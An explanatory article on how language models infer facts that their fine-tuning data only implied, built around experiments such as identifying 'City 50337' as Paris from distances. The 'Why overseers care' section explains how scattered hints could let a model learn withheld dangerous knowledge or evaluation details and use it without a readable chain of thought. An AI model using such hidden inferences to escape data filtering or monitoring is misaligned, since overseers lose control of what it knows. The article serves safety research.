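# How language models put into words facts that their training data only implied, and what this means for oversight

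## What does it mean for a model to state something its training data never said?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text. Most facts that a model can state appeared explicitly somewhere in that text, but some were only implied. If many documents each contain a hint of a fact, a model trained on them can state the fact even though no single document does. Researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. They study it mainly by deliberately withholding a fact, training a model on documents that only hint at it, and then asking the model for the fact.

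In the best-known experiment, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on roughly 5,000 short documents about a place called "City 50337". Each document gave the distance or compass direction between City 50337 and another place, usually a city under its ordinary name. One placed City 50337 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, and another placed it north of Kinshasa. None gave its real name or its country. The researchers then asked the model which city the code stood for, without including any of the documents in the question, and it answered "Paris". They repeated this with codes for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and across the five cities the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

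A person with a globe could work this out too. One distance places City 50337 on a ring around Santiago. A second ring crosses the first at two points at most, and a third usually shows which point is right. The researchers had added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to every distance and rounded the result, so a careful person would want many more than three rings. The rings give a location but not the city's name. Finding the name takes a map, and the documents didn't contain one, so the model had to use geography it had learned in earlier training.

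### Weights, prompts and written reasoning

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine these probabilities. In pretraining, developers run the model on a vast quantity of web pages, books and code, and after each portion they adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a smaller, selected dataset.

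Training changes only a model's weights, so the model has no file of its training documents to consult when it answers a question. It works from the weights and the prompt, which is the text a user has just supplied. It may also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. These steps help the model because each one becomes part of the text from which it computes the next word, and they help an overseer, who can read them.

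In the city experiment, the researchers allowed no chain of thought. The prompt contained a question and a general instruction about a company that gives cities code numbers, but no distances. The step from distances to "Paris" happened inside the network, either during training or while the model was answering, and left no written record.

### The formal definition

Treutlein and colleagues describe each of their experiments in terms of a latent state z, the hidden fact or quantity that the model has to learn. In the city experiment, z is the identity of City 50337; in others it is the bias of a coin, or the arithmetic rule behind a function with a meaningless name. A process φ_T uses z to generate the training documents d_1, d_2, …, d_n that make up the dataset D. A different process φ_E generates the test questions Q from the same z. The researchers fine-tune a model on D and then ask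 it the questions in Q, with nothing from D in the prompt. The task counts as a test of inductive out-of-context reasoning only if a model must learn z from D to do well on Q.

That last condition is why the test questions have to differ in form from the training task. If the researchers had tested the model on more distances, it could have scored well by filling the gaps in a table of distances, since a city close to Santiago is about as far from City 50337 as Santiago is. Its weights would not need to connect City 50337 with Paris. Filling those gaps would not be enough to answer a question about the country City 50337 is in, or about what people there commonly eat. The two skills don't always improve together. On three of the paper's five tasks, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the test questions but no better on the training task.

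Some test questions ask the model to state z, for example by naming a city or saying what a function computes. Answering them is verbalization, and the researchers never trained their models on such questions. They did train on one other type of test question, which asks the model to combine functions, but they held some functions out of that training for the test. Other questions require the model to use z without stating it, for instance by running a function backwards from output to input. A model that passes these can use the fact, whether or not it ever states it.

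### Recalling, reading and deducing

A correct answer about City 50337 would mean much less if a training document had identified it as Paris, because the model would only have memorized a sentence. To guard against memorization, the experiment uses random code numbers, which no pretraining text can link to a city, and adds errors to the distances so that they don't match figures the model might have memorized from real tables.

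In-context learning differs in that the examples are all in the prompt, visible together while the model computes its answer, and the weights don't change. In the city experiment, the model processed each document separately, once, during fine-tuning, and no longer had the documents in view when it was questioned. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents into the prompt, GPT-3.5 identified the cities no better than chance. They take this as a sign that the inference happens during fine-tuning, because a model that cannot combine the documents when they are all in view is unlikely to do so by recalling them from memory while answering. The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, as they admit, because they chose the tasks to show learning from separate documents and did not tune the prompted version.

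The line between induction and deduction is harder to draw. In the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026), one of the researchers behind the city experiment, gives the example of a model asked to name the winner of the literature Nobel in Taylor Swift's birth year. With a chain of thought, the model writes that Swift was born in 1989, then that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. This is in-context reasoning because the middle step is written out. If the model has to answer immediately and still produces "Camilo José Cela", the year 1989 appears nowhere in the text, and Evans presumes that the model combined the two facts in its forward pass, the single run of computation that turns a text into a next word. He counts this as out-of-context reasoning too.

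But documents state both Swift's birth year and the list of laureates, and only the link between them is missing. In the city experiment, each document holds one noisy measurement. No single deductive step leads from any of these to Paris, and the model reaches that conclusion by pooling thousands of them. The reasoning may also happen at a different time. Evans suggests that in cases like the city, part of it happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to store the data. A single hidden location is a far shorter description than 5,000 separate distances and directions.

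A model's ability to do one of these things is poor evidence that it can do the other. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a town named Showing. The models learned each fact perfectly, but they did no better than chance when asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse without a chain of thought. They often succeeded when one of the two facts was real and learned in pretraining. Greenblatt (2025) found in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* that newer models fairly often chain real facts together without written steps. The question about food in the city experiment requires both abilities, because the model must already have inferred the place and must then connect it to its cooking.

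*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) adds a third kind of reasoning to induction and deduction. In abduction, a model uses facts from earlier training to arrive at the hypothesis that would explain some observations. The paper also classes as induction the case where a model can describe a behaviour it was fine-tuned to show. Under the primer's definition, all three kinds involve reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the model's context. "Non-trivial" is a loose term, and Evans notes that other definitions are in use.

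### Telling inference from a lucky guess

A model that has learned nothing about City 50337 might well answer "Paris" when pressed for a name, because Paris is famous. It might likewise answer x + 14 when asked what an unfamiliar function computes. A correct answer therefore proves little unless we know the baseline, which is how often the model would have given that answer anyway.

The obvious baseline is the same model before fine-tuning. On open questions this baseline is too easy to beat, because a model that was not trained on "City 50337" usually declines to answer, and a refusal scores zero. Multiple choice avoids the refusals, so Treutlein and colleagues used the original model as a baseline for those questions. But when the options are neighbouring countries, models tend to choose the one at the geographic centre of the group. The researchers therefore built the options for France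 around Belgium, so that France was one of the surrounding countries, and put the five options in every possible order. In another version, all the wrong answers were large French cities, which a model cannot rule out just by inferring that City 50337 is in France.

For open questions they shuffled the prompts. One experiment had 19 hidden functions, each with its own meaningless name. The model's score and its baseline are then

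- score: the average, over all functions i, of the probability of definition i when the question names function i;
- baseline: the average, over all pairs i and j, of the probability of definition i when the question names function j.

If the model always answers with one of the 19 definitions, the probabilities it gives them for any one name add up to 1, and the baseline is exactly 1/19, about 5%. If it sometimes answers with something irrelevant, the baseline is lower and easier to beat.

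With five cities, a model that always answers "Paris" is right about one and wrong about four, so it scores 20%. Its baseline is also 20%, because it says "Paris" just as often when the question is about Tokyo. A model can score above its baseline only by giving different answers for different codes and matching them correctly. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models tended to answer with the more famous Istanbul, so the researchers chose very well-known cities. The 56% score therefore applies to cities the model was already inclined to name.

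Balesni and colleagues used shuffling in a more sensitive test. For the models that allowed it, they compared the probability each model assigned to the correct answers with the probability it assigned to the same answers shuffled randomly among the questions. A model that could infer the right pairings even weakly should assign the correct answers a higher probability, but these models showed almost no difference. Yet the same models could combine an invented fact with a real one, so the failure may have come partly from the artificial way they had learned the invented facts. A baseline therefore helps researchers avoid mistaking luck for inference, but an experiment can still make an existing ability look absent.

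### Where the term comes from

The term "out-of-context" began as a counterpart to "in-context". It appears in a 2023 workshop paper, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*. Later that year, in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons for the name: the useful information never appears in the same context as the question, and the name prevents confusion with in-context learning. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings of letters. Some training documents defined a string, as in "xyz is Cleopatra", but with a nonsense word in place of "is". Separate documents contained questions and answers about xyz. On new questions, the fine-tuned model did better with strings that had a truthful definition than with strings that had none, so the definitions had influenced answers to questions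 they never appeared with.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term "out-of-context" from earlier work and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. They said a model does this when a training document influences its response to a prompt, even though only someone who understood both texts well would see the connection. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, which included the facts that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt mentioned Latent AI and asked about the weather, and a model passed if it replied in German. They conceded that they had no rigorous account of the understanding involved, and that nearly everything a language model does meets the definition to some degree.

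In both of these studies, some document still states the fact the model needs, either who xyz is or which language Pangolin uses. The city experiment had no such document.

### Why overseers care

Removing every document that states a fact may not keep a model from learning it, as the city experiment shows on a small scale. A reviewer who read all 5,000 documents about City 50337 one at a time, looking for any that revealed its identity, would have no reason to remove any of them. Treutlein and colleagues worry about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, which might remain scattered across descriptions of ordinary laboratory work after a developer had deleted every explicit account. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) raised the same worry about information that developers withhold from a model about the tests they plan to run on it. Reading the model's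 output may not expose such a fact either, because the model can use it without a chain of thought. These findings did not show that the models of the time could work out how to make a pathogen this way, and Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely in 2024, because it would take much more complicated inferences than identifying a capital city from its distances to other cities.

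## What did the first experiments find?

The city experiment has the most striking result of the five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*. The hidden facts in the other four are arithmetic rules, the values of yes-or-no variables and the biases of coins. Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to test different abilities, so the failures are informative too.

The researchers ran the experiments in 2024 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For each task they fine-tuned several copies of a model, usually with new code names and a new set of documents for each copy, and averaged the results. The scores are probabilities, so the 56% for naming cities means that when the researchers asked a fine-tuned model the same question 100 times, on average 56% of its answers were right, excluding refusals.

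| Task | What the model must infer | A typical training document | Documents per model | Models fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | the cities behind five code numbers | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | 25,225 | 10 GPT-3.5, 5 GPT-4 |
| Functions | 19 arithmetic rules | the function "kwoats" turns −75 into −19 | 96,000 | 10 GPT-3.5 |
| Mixture of Functions | which two of five rules are in use | three inputs with their outputs, and no function name | 6,000 | 20 GPT-3.5, 10 GPT-4 |
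| Parity Learning | eight values, each 0 or 1 | the sum of four of the values is odd | 32,000 | 10 GPT-3.5, 5 GPT-4, 20 Llama 3 |
| Coins | the biases of four coins | the coin "KLS" landed heads | 6,000, used four times over | 24 GPT-3.5, 8 GPT-4 |

### Finding a city from distances

For each hidden city, the researchers picked 500 known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. For Paris, that rules out London, Madrid, Rome and Berlin. Without this limit, a model could have located the hidden city by noticing which known cities were close to it. Each known city had one question about distance and one about direction, each phrased five ways, for a total of 5,000 documents. Another 45 documents compared the hidden city with the other hidden cities and with itself.

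The ring around Santiago is a band 500 kilometres wide, because the random error can shift the distance by up to 200 kilometres either way and rounding can shift it by up to another 50. The band covers about 4% of the Earth's surface.

Even exact distances to two cities would not be enough to determine a location. Paris is about 11,650 kilometres from Santiago and 16,960 from Sydney. The only other point on Earth at those distances from both cities is in the Atlantic, west of the Scottish Hebrides and 1,300 kilometres from Paris. The distance to Kinshasa distinguishes the two points, since it is about 6,000 kilometres from Paris and 7,300 from the point in the Atlantic.

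With the noisy figures, the bands around Santiago and Sydney cross at such a shallow angle that they overlap in one long strip containing both points. The documents give 500 distances, which is more than enough to narrow down the location. The random error in each distance has a standard deviation of about 115 kilometres. If the errors are independent and the known cities lie in all directions, the uncertainty in each of the unknown city's two coordinates shrinks to roughly 115 × √(2/500), or 7 kilometres. A careful calculation could therefore find a point inside the city's metropolitan area.

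In predicting distances to faraway cities that were not in the training documents, GPT-3.5 was off by 283 kilometres on average and GPT-4 by about 180. GPT-3.5 did worse on known cities closer than 2,000 kilometres, probably because it had trouble producing distances shorter than those it had trained on. It gave the right compass direction every time, but the researchers considered this trivial.

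An error of 283 kilometres is almost the distance from Paris to London, yet the researchers report that the models could tell those two cities apart. The models had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, and they mistook Ankara for Istanbul even with distances to nearby Turkish cities. They behaved as if they had located each city only roughly and then named the most famous one in the area.

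The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 which of five dishes people commonly eat in the hidden city. When the four wrong dishes came from neighbouring countries, the model gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a blind guess.

### Stating a rule from its outputs

In the Functions task, each document was a few lines of Python code that applied a function to a number, followed by the result. The functions had random six-letter names. In one document, "kwoats" turned −75 into −19. Dividing −75 by 4 and rounding down gives −19, but so does adding 56, so a single document isn't enough to identify the function.

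The inputs ranged from −99 to 98, and a model saw each combination of function and input about 13 times. It could therefore have done well in training by memorizing a table of 3,762 entries. To find out whether it had learned the rules, the researchers asked it to define each function in Python and ran its code on a range of inputs.

GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, but it struggled with those that combine multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2. Some of the failures are hard to explain. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but x + 5 almost never. For x + 5 it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it seems to have learned that the function adds a small number without being able to say which. When a function's random name began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the kind of label Python prints for a function, as if it had misread the question.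 The researchers warn that results for single functions are noisy and might change with another set of runs. Across functions, how well the model computed a function was only weakly linked to how well it defined it.

The models could also often find an input that would make a function return a given value, such as −76, although every training document went from input to output. This is surprising because of the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why the curse doesn't apply here. The functions are simple rules, whereas the earlier experiments used arbitrary links between invented names. Also, a model that has identified a function as x − 1 can use what it has already learned about undoing subtraction.

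Combining functions was much harder. Eight of the 19 functions also appeared in documents that added two functions or fed the output of one into another. The researchers then tested whether the models could combine functions they had only seen alone. The models beat the baseline by 20% when adding or subtracting functions and by only 6% when chaining them, even though the researchers kept the inputs between −15 and 14 to make the arithmetic easier. The task was too hard for models without any training on such combinations.

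GPT-3.5 must have seen functions like x + 14 many times in pretraining, along with examples of their inputs and outputs, so it might just have recognized them. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on a new set of 20 functions that add or subtract a constant of up to 1,000. The models did well on these too and could write the definition of x + 883, so they can't have relied only on recognizing common functions. But adding a constant is still a very familiar kind of rule, so the experiment does not show that a model could state a rule of an unfamiliar kind.

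### When the hidden fact has no name

The Mixture of Functions task gives the model no name to attach the hidden fact to. In the other four tasks, the fact is attached to a name, such as "City 50337" or "kwoats". The name marks the item as something to learn about, and it may give training a convenient place to store the answer. Facts in ordinary text often have no such name.

For each model, the researchers chose two of five functions: x + 5, 3x, x − 1, half of x rounded down, and the remainder when x is divided by 2. Each document used one of the two, picked at random, and showed three inputs with their outputs. In one document, 76 became 75, 45 became 44 and −19 became −20. No document named a function or mentioned that there were two.

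Nothing before the first output shows which of the two functions a document uses. If the pair is x − 1 and 3x and the first input is 19, a model should assign a probability of 50% each to 18 and 57. The first output then identifies the function. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly.

The researchers then showed the models three inputs with the outputs blanked out and asked which of the five functions could have been in use. An answer counted only if it named exactly the two right functions. Five functions make ten possible pairs, so picking two at random would be right 10% of the time. GPT-3.5 beat its baseline but still did poorly. It also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were and what the largest or smallest output for a given input could be.

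In the August 2024 interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans called the result "not that impressive" because it involved only two very simple functions and each document showed three examples. He said the task was meant to rule out the theory that a model needs a name for the hidden fact. It does so only in part, because *Connecting the Dots* notes that the models could still attach what they learned to the distinctive format of the prompts, and the test questions used that format too.

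### A puzzle that gives no partial credit

In Parity Learning, the model has to learn the values of eight variables with meaningless five-letter names. Four of them equal 1 and four equal 0. Each document adds up four to six of the variables and gives only a 0 if the sum is even or a 1 if it is odd.

In principle this is easy. Each of the 32,000 training documents is an equation, and eight suitable equations are enough to solve for eight unknowns. At least one of the eight must add up five variables, because swapping every 0 and 1 would not change any sum of four or six variables.

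The parity task is hard for a system that learns by small adjustments. In the city task, a roughly correct location gives roughly correct distances, so training can improve the guess bit by bit. In a parity sum, a model that knows three of the four variables but nothing about the fourth can do no better than a coin flip. Because partial knowledge helps so little, parity is a standard example of a hard problem in machine learning theory.

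The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the correct values an average probability of 80% when asked for them directly, in Python or in plain English, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The models could also use the values in other ways, such as determining which of two words a program would print or whether two variables were equal. After training on thousands of documents in which the answer was always 0 or 1, they tended to give that kind of answer to everything. For several of these tests, the researchers therefore added a few worked examples with other variables to the prompt to show the expected format.

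This is the only task that was also run on an open model, Meta's Llama 3, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Both versions beat the baseline, so the effect doesn't depend on an undisclosed feature of OpenAI's service. But the Llama models had twelve times as many training examples as the GPT models, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### How many flips does it take to know a coin?

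The hidden fact in the Coins task is a probability. Of the four coins, two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails to the same degree. For half of the fine-tuned models, the biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time, and for the other half, 80%. Each document reported a single flip, sometimes indirectly, for example by printing "success" if a bet on heads had won.

A single flip carries very little information about whether a coin's bias is 0.7 or 0.8. To see how many flips it takes to tell the two apart, suppose that someone flips the coin n times, picks a cut-off and answers "0.8" if the share of heads lies above it. For a coin with bias b, the share of heads varies around b with a standard deviation of √(b(1 − b)/n). That comes to √0.21/√n for the 0.7 coin and √0.16/√n for the 0.8 coin. In a bell curve, 10% of cases lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above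 the middle. To be right 90% of the time with either coin, the cut-off therefore has to lie 1.28 standard deviations above 0.7 and also 1.28 standard deviations below 0.8. The gap of 0.1 between the two biases must have room for both:

0.1 = 1.28 × (√0.21 + √0.16) / √n

n = (1.28 × (√0.21 + √0.16) / 0.1)² ≈ 121

With 121 flips, the 0.7 coin lands heads about 85 times on average and the 0.8 coin about 97 times, and the cut-off between them is about 91. Treutlein and colleagues used exact probabilities instead of a bell curve and got 122 flips. The training data contained 1,500 documents about each coin, and a model had to combine information from at least 122 of them to tell the coins apart this reliably. Being right 95% of the time takes 200 flips.

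When the researchers asked the models directly whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, all of them preferred 0.8, but the models trained on the 0.8 coins preferred it more strongly. From the strength of the preference alone, the researchers could tell which coins a model had trained on for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The training had therefore left a measurable trace of the exact bias, but someone with only one of these models, and no others to compare it with, would have got the answer "0.8" whichever coins it had trained on.

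The models learned biases that were too strong, which may explain their wrong answers. When they predicted flips, they gave the favoured side of a 0.7 coin a probability of about 0.82, and that of a 0.8 coin about 0.97. A model that has learned 0.82 and must choose between 0.7 and 0.8 should choose 0.8, so its answer may be an accurate report of a mistaken belief. The researchers tested this by scoring the models' written estimates against the learned biases instead of the true ones. GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so the test was inconclusive. The researchers don't know why the learned biases were too strong. The cause may be the earlier training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which is known to make models overconfident in their favourite answers, or some undisclosed detail of OpenAI's fine-tuning method.

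On easier questions, GPT-3.5 did better than chance at saying which side a coin favoured and at betting accordingly, but it could not tell the biased coins from the fair ones. GPT-4 did very well on all of these.

### The same documents in a prompt

GPT-3.5 could not identify the cities when the documents were in its prompt, and the researchers tried the same method on the other four tasks. They used 10, 100 or 200 documents, chosen for their relevance to the question, and did not let the model write out any reasoning. On average, this worked worse than fine-tuning on every task. The model also essentially failed on Coins and Parity Learning, but it beat the baseline on the two function tasks. On a few individual tests, such as chaining functions, it did better with the documents in its prompt than with fine-tuning.

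The model had enough information in the prompt but could not work out the answer in one step. The prompt's 200 documents were far fewer than the thousands used in fine-tuning, but 200 flips of one coin are enough to distinguish a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 with 95% confidence, and 200 parity sums are far more than are needed to solve for eight variables. Going from 10 documents to 200 hardly helped, and it made results worse on Mixture of Functions.

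That is little evidence of what a model could do if allowed to reason in writing. With a chain of thought, it could count the heads or solve the equations line by line, but Treutlein and colleagues left that experiment to others. In early trials with documents in the prompt, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, also did better than GPT-3.5 on the free-form city questions, but worse than the fine-tuned models.

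Later work shows how much the comparison depends on the task and the model. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), researchers put sequences of coin flips into the prompts of several small open models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. According to the summary in *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), such models, given enough flips, update their estimate of a coin's bias roughly as prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. This suggests that some language models can learn a bias from a prompt, even though GPT-3.5 failed on the Coins task. But these models had an easier task, because they saw plain flips of one coin and had to predict the next, whereas GPT-3.5 had to answer questions about the coin.

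*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with learning from the prompt on artificial languages with precise grammars. Every model scored nearly perfectly after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. Learning from the prompt usually scored lower, though it came close in three models of about 7 billion weights. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning is consistently worse than learning from the prompt for absorbing new facts. The advantage of fine-tuning in the 2024 experiments therefore may not extend beyond their five tasks and GPT-3.5.

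### Does a bigger model do better?

GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They left out the Functions task because of the cost. They suggest that the ability may grow as models get bigger, but there is little evidence for this.

The comparison includes only two models, and OpenAI had not disclosed how they differ. GPT-4 may have a different design, different training data or a different fine-tuning procedure behind the same service. Some of its lead may also come from abilities other than inferring hidden facts. In the Coins task, for example, a model has to turn what it knows about a coin into a sensible bet, and the researchers attributed part of GPT-4's advantage to better general reasoning. When the models had to choose directly between 0.7 and 0.8, where general reasoning helps less, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5.

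The two Llama 3 models allow a cleaner comparison because they differ in size but had the same fine-tuning. The smaller one did better when asked directly for the hidden values, while the larger one did better at using them in some other tests. This is evidence against a simple rule that bigger models are better at stating what they have inferred, but it comes from only one task.

The comparison may understate GPT-4's ability, because the researchers chose the fine-tuning settings by testing them on GPT-3.5 and then used the same ones for GPT-4. Evans made this point in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. He also said that two data points were too few to predict how the next model would perform, and that he would like four or five. He guessed that future models might not be much better at these particular tasks.

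### How far are these tasks from real training data?

Treutlein and colleagues doubted that 2024 models would put implied facts into words in situations that matter for safety. One reason was that the results varied a good deal between runs and depended on the wording of the prompts, especially in the Mixture of Functions task.

The researchers also made the task easier for the models in several ways. Every document in a training set was about the same few hidden facts, whereas in real training data the relevant documents would be scattered among a huge number of irrelevant ones. They wrote most of the documents as Python code because that had worked better in early trials, and for some tests they tried several wordings and kept the one that worked best. The scores therefore reflect favourable conditions, and a model trained on ordinary text would probably do worse.

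But there are also reasons to expect more. Real training data are more varied than 25,000 near-identical sentences about distances, and the researchers think this variety might help a model to generalize. They also did not search thoroughly for the best training settings. Evans said in the interview that nobody yet knew the best way to fine-tune models for such tasks, or how to prompt them to bring out what they had learned. If that is right, some of the failures may be due to the test rather than the models. The Coins task is a clear example, since the models' probabilities contained information that their answers did not.

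### Tests on newer models

The 2024 scores come from models that are now old, and few researchers have repeated the tasks on newer ones. The reading list in Evans's primer has only three other papers under inductive out-of-context reasoning. Two are about how models behave or describe themselves after fine-tuning. The third, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), reran Locations and Functions on Google's Gemma 3 12B, and the results depended heavily on which layers were trained. None of these results show how often a leading model of 2026 would name the hidden city. Evans noted in 2024 that newer models were already far better than GPT-3 at calculating without written steps, which might help them on these tasks.

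A related experiment gives a reason to be cautious about distances in particular. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks from scratch on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities. The training data contained code numbers for the cities and answers to questions about them, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross, but no coordinates. One network learned all seven tasks together, and its internal activity came to resemble a map of the world.

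Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them from one task at a time. The fine-tuning data also included some of the original data and a small set of examples from all the tasks. After training on angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks as well, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Training on distances together with another task gave worse results than training on the other task alone. A network that had the new cities in its data from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their position in mid-ocean did not cause these failures.

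So a network can learn to predict a new city's distances without placing the city on the map it uses for everything else. GPT-3.5 was given only distances and compass directions for City 50337, yet it connected the city with French food. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the size of the networks and the fact that Park's had learned no language. The most important difference may be that Park's networks had to represent a city that was not in their earlier training, whereas GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to link a new name to it.

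## How does training turn scattered evidence into something a model can say?

In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 only to predict things such as distances and function outputs. No training document required it to identify City 50337, yet it often could. Treutlein and colleagues posted their paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where the researcher Steven Byrnes commented with an explanation. He argued that the model already had the concept and the words for it, and that fine-tuning only had to connect a new name to them.

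### A new name for an old concept

Byrnes took the function x − 176 as his example. GPT-4 can discuss this function sensibly when a user types it in, so some pattern of activity inside the network must stand for it. A network processes text in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word), changes them and passes them on. In Byrnes's picture, a fine-tuned model that reads a question about a function named f goes through three steps:

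1. The earliest layers register that the text is about f.
2. Slightly later layers enter the state that stands for x − 176.
3. The remaining layers draw inferences from that state and produce suitable words.

The original model could already do step 3, because predicting code and mathematics homework requires it. For example, it could give the result of subtracting 6 from x − 170. Only the link from step 1 to step 2 was missing. Byrnes supposed that before fine-tuning, the name f activates every concept slightly, by a random amount. Each training document then strengthens the link to the right concept a little, until the name activates x − 176 much as the formula itself would.

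This would explain why the models could answer kinds of questions that weren't in their training. A model that processes "City 50337" much as it processes "Paris" can use everything it has learned about Paris, including its food. The hidden fact doesn't need a name. Byrnes suggested that in Mixture of Functions, the format of the prompt could serve the same purpose as a name, or fine-tuning might make the model activate the right concept on any input. The concept can also be new to the model, as long as the model can assemble it from familiar parts, as it can with "Gandalf as a Martian pirate". Byrnes concluded that the results were unsurprising and that "reasoning" was a dubious word for them.

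In the post itself, Treutlein and colleagues had similarly guessed that a model probably learns an internal representation of each code name that encodes the hidden value. But a new vocabulary entry for the name could not be the whole mechanism, because the models still recognized a name when a leading space changed how it split into tokens, and they could pick out the right name when given the value.

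One of the researchers agreed that Byrnes's explanation was possible, but noted that the models predicted their training data much more reliably than they stated the hidden fact. If fine-tuning only linked names to concepts, a model that computes a function well should also define it well. Across models and functions, accuracy at computing a function outside the training range was only weakly correlated with accuracy at defining it (about 0.16). One model scored 82% at computing 1.75x on inputs outside that range, but its definitions included 1.5x, 2x and 3.5x. Its outputs fitted the true function much better than its own definitions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught it a way to compute the function that did not depend on a concept it could put into words.

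### How weak hints add up

Byrnes's account works only if thousands of documents, each nearly uninformative, can together single out one concept among a great many. A small, simplified mathematical model shows how they could, but nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 works this way.

The same principle applies to a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, 100 flips give on average 40 more heads than tails, with a typical error of about 9. After 10,000 flips, the average surplus is 4,000 and the typical error is only about 92. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of flips, but the error grows only in proportion to the square root of that number.

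For each document, training computes a gradient, which shows how to change the weights so that the text becomes more probable. Suppose that training can change only one thing: a vector v, or list of d numbers, that the model adds to its activations whenever it reads "City 50337". Suppose also that one direction in the space of activations stands for Paris, and let u be a vector of length 1 in that direction. Document i then changes v by

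g_i = a·u + e_i

The term a·u is a weak push towards Paris that all the documents share. The term e_i covers everything peculiar to document i, such as the random error in its distance, and we treat it as a push of length σ in a random direction. After n documents,

v = n·a·u + (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n)

The shared pushes all point the same way, so their lengths add up to n·a. The random pushes mostly cancel, and their sum has a typical length of only σ√n. Because this sum could point anywhere in d dimensions, only about σ√(n/d) of it lies along any one other direction, such as the direction for some unrelated concept. With d = 4,000 and a shared push 200 times weaker than the random one, the numbers are:

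| Documents | Push towards Paris | Typical random push along one unrelated direction | All random pushes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005σ | 0.016σ | σ |
| 100 | 0.5σ | 0.16σ | 10σ |
| 5,000 | 25σ | 1.1σ | 71σ |

A single document moves the model towards Paris, but by chance it moves the model further in a typical unrelated direction. After 5,000 documents, roughly the number for each city in the 2024 experiment, the total movement towards Paris is 22 times the movement in a typical unrelated direction.

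In real training, the updates change as the model learns and shrink as its predictions improve. They also reinforce everything the documents have in common, not just the fact they imply. This may be why the parity models, trained on thousands of documents ending in 0 or 1, tended to answer everything with a 0 or a 1. Nearby cities are hard to separate for a related reason. Most distances that fit Paris also roughly fit Brussels, so the documents push the model towards both, and only the small differences favour Paris.

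Parity Learning does not fit the small model. Partial knowledge helps so little in this task that the training examples give no shared push to a model that starts with no idea of the values. GPT-3.5 still learned most of the values, so something else must have started the process. Perhaps GPT-3.5 happened to lean slightly towards the right values for a few variables, which would make the sums informative about the others.

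### Looking inside a fine-tuned model

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B often did little more than add one vector. They used LoRA adapters, which leave a layer's table of weights W unchanged and add the product of two much thinner tables, B and A. For an input x, the output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx, apart from a scaling factor. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the adapter can add. Wang and colleagues used a rank of 64 and compared adapters in every layer with an adapter in a single layer.

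Besides Locations and Functions, the researchers reran a task in which the hidden fact is the model's own habit. They trained the model to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in various made-up scenarios, without labelling either option. They then tested whether it could identify itself as risky or safe. An adapter in one layer, around layer 22, did as well on this task as adapters throughout the network.

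On Locations and Functions, the model with adapters in every layer failed almost completely to name the city or define the function. With a single adapter in an early or middle layer, it did well on the function 3x + 2, and with one in layers 14 to 16 it had some success at identifying Tokyo. Wang and colleagues think a single adapter probably works better because it avoids overfitting, which means fitting the training documents in a way that doesn't generalize. If so, linking a name to a concept is only one way for a model to predict distances, and a model with more adjustable weights may find another.

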